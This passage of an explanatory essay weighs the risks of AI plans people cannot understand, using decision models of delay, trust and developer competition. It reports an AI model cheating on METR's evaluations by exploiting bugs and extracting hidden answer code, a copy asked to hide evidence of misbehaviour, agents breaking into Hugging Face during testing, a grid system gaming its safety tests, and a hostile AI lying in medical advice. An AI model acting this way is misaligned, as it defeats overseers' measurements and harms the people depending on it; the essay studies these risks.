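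Current models can cheat on tasks as well as write overlong answers. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies that the task didn't allow. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

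METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, and the estimate depended almost entirely on how it scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
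| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest would put the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The highest, taken at face value, would make it more than twenty times as capable. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports that OpenAI also acknowledges cheating in its documentation.

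These results show that a leading model often finds ways to score well without doing the task as intended. They don't give a rate for ordinary use, because METR thinks the instructions and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. Under a confidentiality agreement, OpenAI had to approve METR's post, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

At least once, the consequences have reached beyond the test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing an evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to reports that OpenAI and METR published the following month.

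### From cheating to catastrophe

Reward hacking is well documented, both in MONA's small experiments and in leading models. Nobody has seen an over-optimised plan cause a catastrophe, so any estimate of that risk is an extrapolation. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) accept that most known examples of reward hacking are benign and that designers can usually correct the objective afterwards. They still expect catastrophe from a sufficiently capable system that pursues a fixed objective based on outcomes.

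They illustrate this with an AI system that maintains the software for an electricity grid and has to reduce power cuts. Most cuts happen because safety equipment shuts down part of the grid when a sensor reading gets too high. The system raises the permitted readings and alters the simulator so that its software still passes the safety tests. Power cuts become less frequent until there is a catastrophic blackout. The danger in this example comes from the system's competence, because an incompetent system would be unlikely to get such a change accepted.

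Designers could forbid that particular plan once they had thought of it. Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many others to list. They prove that a safe objective must contain at least this many bits of information about what people want:

$$\frac{1}{p} \times D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(v)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\varepsilon)\big)$$

Here *v* is the lowest acceptable value of the result, and ε is close to the value people would get from a system that pursued an unrelated goal. The number *p* is the chance that a capable system could bring about the outcome that is easiest to reach. The second factor is the KL divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities *v* and ε.

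If *v* is 0.5 and ε is 0.001, the second factor is about 4 bits. If *p* is one in a billion, the objective needs about 4 billion bits, or 500 megabytes. Each comparison between two answers supplies at most one bit, so even 300,000 comparisons would supply far too few. Language models also learn from enormous amounts of human writing, which contains a great deal about what people value, but nobody knows how many useful bits it supplies. Marklund and colleagues think the real requirement could be millions or billions of terabytes, but their conclusion depends heavily on guesses about such quantities.

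It also depends on assuming that learning about one outcome reveals nothing about the others. Grouping similar outcomes relaxes this assumption, but a system still can't generalise from one group to another. People's preferences have much more structure than that. Someone who rejects one plan because it would use up the oxygen will reject every other plan that would do so, however different it is otherwise. A system that understood the reason could rule out a huge number of disasters at once, if its objective gave it cause to use that understanding.

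The theorem also describes a system that knows its environment and finds the best plan for its objective. Today's models are usually fixed after training and don't explicitly maximise anything when people use them. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether such models could behave as if they did. They also prove that a suitably limited amount of optimisation can improve on the starting point even with a poor objective, but the proof doesn't show how to find that amount.

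The experiments are only somewhat reassuring. The decline that Gao and colleagues measured was gradual, and better reward models reduced it. But they warn against extrapolating, because their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately and the curves might not hold for models that could. A gradual decline in the quality of answers is also weak evidence about the electricity grid, where the harm comes all at once.

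People are more likely to get a warning if AI systems misbehave openly. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct was fairly overt and that OpenAI had detected and shared incidents, since this suggests that developers would also notice more dangerous tendencies. It judged that the model was not far more capable than its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. But in some incidents the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR would therefore worry more if future models appeared to misbehave much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. The amount of cheating people detect would then be a poorer guide to how much occurs.

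## How to weigh the lost value against the risk

The value people lose by refusing plans they can't understand and the harm those plans do both vary greatly from case to case, so no single figure can settle whether to use them. A short calculation for an individual plan can at least show which facts matter most.

### A break-even rule

Defenders of black boxes weigh the value of a right answer against the cost of a wrong one, compared with doing nothing. The same reasoning works for an opaque plan if people compare it with the best understandable plan instead. Let *G* be the extra benefit if the opaque plan succeeds and *s* the chance that it does. Let *L* be the loss if it ends in disaster and *d* the chance of that. If it neither succeeds nor ends in disaster, suppose people are no better or worse off than with the understandable plan. The opaque plan is then worth using when

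$$sG > dL$$

In an invented case, an opaque treatment would remove 30 more points of disease burden than the best understandable one, where a point stands for a fixed amount of illness and early death. A disaster would cost 10,000 points. If the treatment must either succeed or end in disaster, *s* is 1 − *d*, and the two sides balance when

$$d = \frac{G}{G+L} = \frac{30}{10{,}030} \approx 0.3\%$$

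People should refuse the treatment if the chance of disaster is higher than that. If staged trials could limit the loss to 100 points, the highest acceptable chance would rise to 30/130, or about 23%.

If an opaque treatment removes 100 points and an understandable one removes 70, people who choose the opaque one take its risk for only the extra 30. The risk worth taking for an opaque plan therefore shrinks as AI systems get better at finding plans people can follow.

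### Probabilities nobody can measure well

The chance of disaster greatly affects the answer but is very hard to measure. To show from experience, with the usual 95% confidence, that the chance is below 0.3%, people would have to carry out about 1,000 comparable plans without a disaster. If the true chance were 0.3%, they would have a 95% chance of causing at least one disaster in the process. None of the experiments on over-optimisation and cheating measured how often a plan ends in disaster.

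People therefore have to rely on judgement, and small disagreements can reverse the decision. Suppose one expert puts the chance of disaster at 0.1% and another at 1%. The treatment gains about 20 points on average under the first estimate and loses about 70 under the second. An overseer who finds the two equally credible should use the average, 0.55%, and refuse. Someone who is 90% sure that the treatment is perfectly safe, but thinks the chance of disaster is 5% if it isn't, faces an overall chance of 0.5% and may also have to refuse.

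If the loss were limited to 100 points, the same experts would agree, because both of their estimates are far below 23%, as is an estimate of 10%. Finding ways to limit the damage may therefore be more useful than arguing further about its probability.

### Whether people can undo the choice

A trial limits the damage only if it reveals the problem in time. Suppose the opaque treatment has a 10% chance of disaster. Releasing it to everyone would lose 973 points on average. If a trial caught every disaster and limited the damage from each to 100 points, the average result would be a gain of 17. But if the trial missed one disaster in 20, the average would fall to a loss of about 33. The trial would have to catch more than 98% of disasters to be worth running. It may be able to do that for a compound whose harm appears within weeks, but not for a system that behaves well until the trial ends.

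People can also wait and learn more. Suppose the chance of disaster is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1%, and a year of study would show which. Using the treatment now would lose 25 points on average. Waiting a year and using it only if the chance turned out to be 0.1% would gain 10 points on average, minus the benefit lost during that year. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones cites work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman showing that it can be best to delay a technology with large benefits and large harms if the harms are partly irreversible.

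Refusing a plan is usually easier to reverse than carrying it out, since people can approve the plan later, though that will not help patients who die in the meantime.

### Limiting what an AI can influence

Another way to limit the damage is to control what the AI knows. In the working paper *Friend or Foe* (2025), Drew Fudenberg of MIT and Annie Liang of Northwestern University study this using the example of cardiac ablation, a treatment for irregular heartbeat. Doctors now recommend it based on a patient's age and a few summary statistics. An AI that also knew the timing of each patient's episodes, or what the patient ate, might be much better at identifying who would benefit. But it might also be misaligned and try to get the wrong patients treated.

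In the model, a designer chooses which attributes of the patients to reveal, and the AI reports how those attributes relate to the need for treatment. The designer then treats every group in which at least half the patients appear to need treatment. Each needed treatment scores 1, each unneeded treatment scores −1, and not treating a patient scores 0. The designer knows from past data what share of patients need treatment, and would reject any report that contradicted that figure.

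A hostile AI can still do a lot of harm. Suppose 40% of patients need treatment, and the designer reveals an attribute that 40% of patients have. In the best case, those are exactly the patients who need treatment and the AI reports this, so the average score is 0.4 per patient. In the worst case, the attribute is just as informative, but the AI lies and reports that nobody with the attribute needs treatment and that two-thirds of the others do. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so the lie is consistent with the data. The designer treats 60% of patients, none of whom need it, and the average score is −0.6.

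Revealing less reduces both the possible harm and the possible benefit:

| What the AI sees | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing ("distrust") | 0 | 0 |
| An attribute that just under 20% of patients have ("hedge") | about −0.2 | about 0.2 |
| An attribute that 40% of patients have ("trust") | −0.6 | 0.4 |

These are the corners of what Fudenberg and Liang call the efficient frontier, the set of choices where the designer can't improve the best case without worsening the worst. The designer risks one point for each point of possible gain when moving from distrust to hedge, and two when moving from hedge to trust. The AI can persuade the designer to treat the larger group at the trust point but not at the hedge point, because there it would require more than 40% of all patients to need treatment.

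A designer who cares equally about every point and expects one of these two extremes should choose trust if the chance of a misaligned AI is below a third. Between a third and a half, hedge is best, and above a half the designer should show the AI nothing. These limits are high because the harm from an unneeded treatment is only as large as the benefit from a needed one. If the harm were 100 times the benefit, the designer should show the AI nothing once the chance of misalignment passed about 1%, as the break-even rule implies.

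If fewer than a third of patients need treatment, the hedge point disappears and the frontier is a straight line between distrust and trust. Fudenberg and Liang also let the designer choose how informative an attribute could be. They find that a moderately cautious designer should look for attributes that could prove a few patients need treatment, but couldn't prove that anyone doesn't. If 20% of patients need treatment and the designer weighs the best and worst cases equally, the ideal attribute would single out about 11% of them. Even a hostile AI could then do slightly less harm, because some of the patients it got treated would need the treatment.

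The designer never has to understand the AI's reasoning, because the protection comes from limiting how many patients it can affect. This makes the model a useful guide to opaque medical advice. It is a poor guide to long plans, because its AI makes a single set of recommendations, never acts by itself, and is either entirely helpful or entirely hostile. A chemical reaction that spread through the ocean could not be limited in the same way, since it would have no equivalent of the 11% of patients.

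### The cost of waiting

About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. How much delay people should accept for safety depends partly on whose lives count.

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) concludes that standard utilitarians, who want to maximise the total well-being of everyone who might ever live, should put safety before speed. With very advanced technology, an enormous number of people could live happy lives across the reachable universe, so every year of delay means that a great many such lives never happen. But if that future could last a billion years, a one-year delay would lose only a billionth of it, while raising the chance of reaching it by one percentage point would be worth a delay of 10 million years.

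The calculation is very different if only people now alive count. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers this view and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live, and that a successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching increases life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%, since 3% of 1,400 is about 40.

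People can usually wait for a safer system instead. On these assumptions, cutting the risk by one percentage point raises life expectancy by 14 years, while waiting a year lowers it by about 34 years because roughly 2.5% of people die before they can benefit. That reduction in risk is therefore worth about five months of delay to people now alive, compared with 10 million years when all future people are counted.

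Bostrom gives a formula for the best time to launch. If the risk starts at 50%, it gives these results:

| How much the risk falls each year | Best time to wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of its current level | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

It makes sense to wait longest when safety research progresses at a moderate speed, because waiting achieves little if the research is very slow and needn't last long if it is very fast.

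In a more detailed version, Bostrom assumes that safety improves fastest just after developers have a system they can study. The best policy is then often to build the system quickly and pause for months or a few years before using it widely. Such a pause would suit a rule about opaque plans, since researchers could use the time to work out which of the system's plans they could explain or check.

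The 97% figure has little bearing on such a rule, because people could refuse opaque plans and still use AI. Suppose an AI limited to understandable plans could safely raise life expectancy to 1,000 years. The choice would then be between 1,000 years and 1,400, and people should accept at most a 29% risk for the extra 400 years. If the limited AI could reach 1,300 years, they should accept at most about 7%. The figure also depends on the size of the benefit. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the original 40, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

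Many people reject the reasoning. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom treats Bostrom's paper as an argument for speeding up AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic said the paper's calculation leaves out nearly every moral and practical problem and predicted that people would still quote it as support for acceleration. Bostrom replied that, all things considered, he would not endorse the paper's view of whose lives count, but he thought it could be one part of a better view. His paper also says that its analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

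Even among people now alive, someone with a year to live has much less to lose from an early launch than a healthy teenager. A dying patient can reasonably accept an opaque treatment that a healthy person would refuse, and the treatment may endanger only that patient. Launching an AI system that could kill everyone would also expose the teenager to a risk that only the patient might have reason to accept.

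### Why longer lives justify more risk

Jones asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster economic growth. In his simplest model, using AI for *T* years multiplies each person's consumption by *e* to the power *gT*, while humanity survives with probability *e* to the power −*δT*. Here *g* is the growth rate and *δ* the yearly risk of extinction. People should go on using the AI until

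$$v(c) = \frac{g}{\delta}$$

where *v(c)* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year, so *v* is about 6. If AI raises growth to 10% a year with a 1% yearly risk, people should stop when *v* reaches 10.

How long people should use the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Suppose the yearly risk of extinction is 1%. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, people should use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra consumption loses its value faster, which Jones thinks is more plausible, they should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, they should never start in either case. Jones made up both yearly risk figures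 for illustration, and nobody knows which is closer to the truth.

He then lets AI reduce deaths from other causes. In this version people face a single risk of extinction at the start, and the table shows the highest they should accept if extra consumption loses its value fairly quickly:

| What AI does for consumption | Death rate stays at 1% a year | Death rate falls to 0.5% a year |
|---|---|---|
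| Raises growth from 2% to 10% a year | 4.9% | 29.0% |
| Makes it unlimited at once | 7.1% | 30.4% |

Even unlimited wealth justifies little extra risk, because a person who already has plenty gains little from more. An extra year of life doesn't lose its value in the same way. Jones writes that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units", so people can trade one directly against the other. In his simplest example, which doesn't discount the future, doubling everyone's lifespan from 100 to 200 years would justify an extinction risk of up to 50%.

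This makes medicine one of the strongest cases for taking risks with AI, but one cure would add far fewer years than doubling everyone's lifespan. By the same reasoning, a treatment that extended a 100-year life by three years would justify at most about a 3% risk of extinction. The justified risk would be even lower if a treatment people understand could provide some of those years.

Jones finds that giving more weight to the future can raise the acceptable risk above 90% if AI lowers the death rate. This result differs from that of *Astronomical Waste* because Jones assumes that people who refuse the AI, and their descendants, never get the longer lives, while *Astronomical Waste* assumes that people who wait can still have the whole future later. Jones accepts that waiting may be best while the risk is still falling. Houlden (2024) extended the model to include pauses, and after correcting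 an error in his code in 2025, he found that some pauses were worthwhile.

Jones and Bostrom also treat a 10% chance that everybody dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, since each person's risk of dying is the same in both cases. Many people think extinction is worse, because it also prevents everything people might have gone on to do. Anyone who agrees should accept less risk than these models imply.

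People can also spend money to reduce the risk. US policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than the country produces per person in a year. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) finds that spending at least 1% of national output a year would be justified in most of the cases it considers, even if future generations are given no weight. Some of that money could go towards making opaque plans checkable, so people could use more of them safely.

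### Competition between developers

The calculations so far assume a single decision-maker who weighs everyone's gains and losses. In practice several developers compete, and if only one accepts the restriction, it may lose customers to the others.

Suppose two developers share a market worth 100 points, and each must decide whether to limit its AI to plans people can understand. If both keep the limit or both drop it, each gets 50 points. If only one drops it, that developer gets 80 and the other gets 20. Each developer that drops the limit adds a 2% chance of a disaster in which each developer would lose 1,000 points, an average loss of 20 points each.

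| | B keeps the restriction | B drops the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the restriction | A 50, B 50 | A 0, B 60 |
| A drops the restriction | A 60, B 0 | A 10, B 10 |

A gets 10 more points by dropping the restriction, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both drop it and get 10 points each, though they could have had 50 each if both had kept it. The table leaves out the harm to everyone else, so the public would lose even more.

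If both developers thought that dropping the restriction added more than a 3% chance of disaster, they would keep it for their own sake. But developers will disagree about the risk, and the most optimistic one is likely to drop the restriction first. The others would then have to follow or lose business. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, adds that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept larger risks than humanity as a whole should. Sharing safety techniques with them may not always help, because they could then deploy a system they would otherwise have considered too risky.

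The pressure may grow if AI systems start to speed up AI research. In the 2026 interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the philosopher Toby Ord points out that under steady progress, a laboratory that starts a year behind stays about a year behind. If progress suddenly accelerates, the leader's advantage could grow to the equivalent of many years. A developer might then see even a brief restriction as giving up the race.

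A developer might lose less from the restriction than it fears. In the MONA experiments, the restricted models earned lower measured rewards but did the real task better. A company with such a model could attract customers who can recognize the better work, though the model's lower scores might put off other customers.

A developer that is ahead can also use some of its lead to be cautious. Bostrom considers this one of the more attractive kinds of pause, because it needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. It would be short, since he estimates current leads at a few months. Governments could require every developer to follow the same rule, but he warns that sensible safety standards are hard to specify and that an international ban might drive development into secret programmes. He thinks the United States and China might agree to a short pause in large training runs,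 with inspectors confirming that the biggest data centres are idle. A rule about opaque plans would be harder to enforce, because inspectors would have to examine how developers trained their systems and how they used the results.

### Rules based on what is at stake

Instead of restricting every plan, people could allow opaque ones where little can go wrong. The break-even rule gives a rough idea of how strict they should be. Each row below assumes that the opaque plan would bring 30 points more than the best understandable one:

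| Where people would use the plan | Worst loss | Highest acceptable chance of disaster | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| On cells in a dish | 1 point | 97% | Allow opaque plans |
| In a small staged trial | 100 points | 23% | Allow opaque plans if the trial would reveal the harm |
| Across a whole country | 10,000 points | 0.3% | Require a plan that people can understand, with help if necessary |
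| In the oceans or atmosphere | 1,000,000 points | 0.003% | Allow only plans whose effects people can follow before anyone acts |

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for such distinctions. It proves that a person should let an AI make every kind of decision only if its values almost perfectly match their own and they trust its beliefs. Handing over one kind of decision requires much less. For example, people let financial advisers invest their money even though they would rather not pay the fees.

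Their mathematical example is a bet on rain. A woman thinks rain is 50% likely, and an AI will put the chance at either 60% or 40%. She knows that it always rains when the AI answers 60% and never when it answers 40%. Letting the AI decide whether to take a bet on rain can't leave her worse off on average than deciding without it. Yet if she heard it answer 60%, she would be certain of rain and would take bets that the AI would refuse. She can safely leave this decision to the AI without agreeing with it, but she can't infer from this whether to let it choose her doctor.

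A rule based on stakes can also be too cautious, because refusing to act can do irreversible harm. If a new disease were about to kill millions and the only promising defence were an opaque plan, a ban on nationwide opaque plans could cause more deaths than it prevented. The rule could include an exception for emergencies, but a developer or government that wanted to avoid the rule would then have a reason to declare an emergency.

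A more serious objection is that someone has to judge the stakes before anyone carries out the plan, and people who can't follow a plan may not be able to tell whether it is reversible. A proposed small trial could be the first step of something much larger, or several trials that look harmless could together cause a disaster. An AI that gets more freedom for low-stakes plans also has a reason to make its plans look low-stakes. Herrmann and colleagues note that a more capable agent has options people lack and may get into situations they would never have faced, so its record on familiar problems can be a poor guide.

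People can partly answer this objection by classifying plans according to the limits people can set on their effects, and ignoring what the AI predicts. If an opaque plan can do nothing except choose one compound for 100 volunteers, at a dose that doctors control, its worst effects are limited however the AI chose the compound. The doctors still have to know that the compound can't spread from person to person and that the AI can't use the trial to influence anything else, but they can often establish both without understanding why the compound works. Nobody can set such limits in advance on a plan that has to act on the oceans, or on one that the AI must keep adjusting through systems it controls, so people would have to understand the plan itself.
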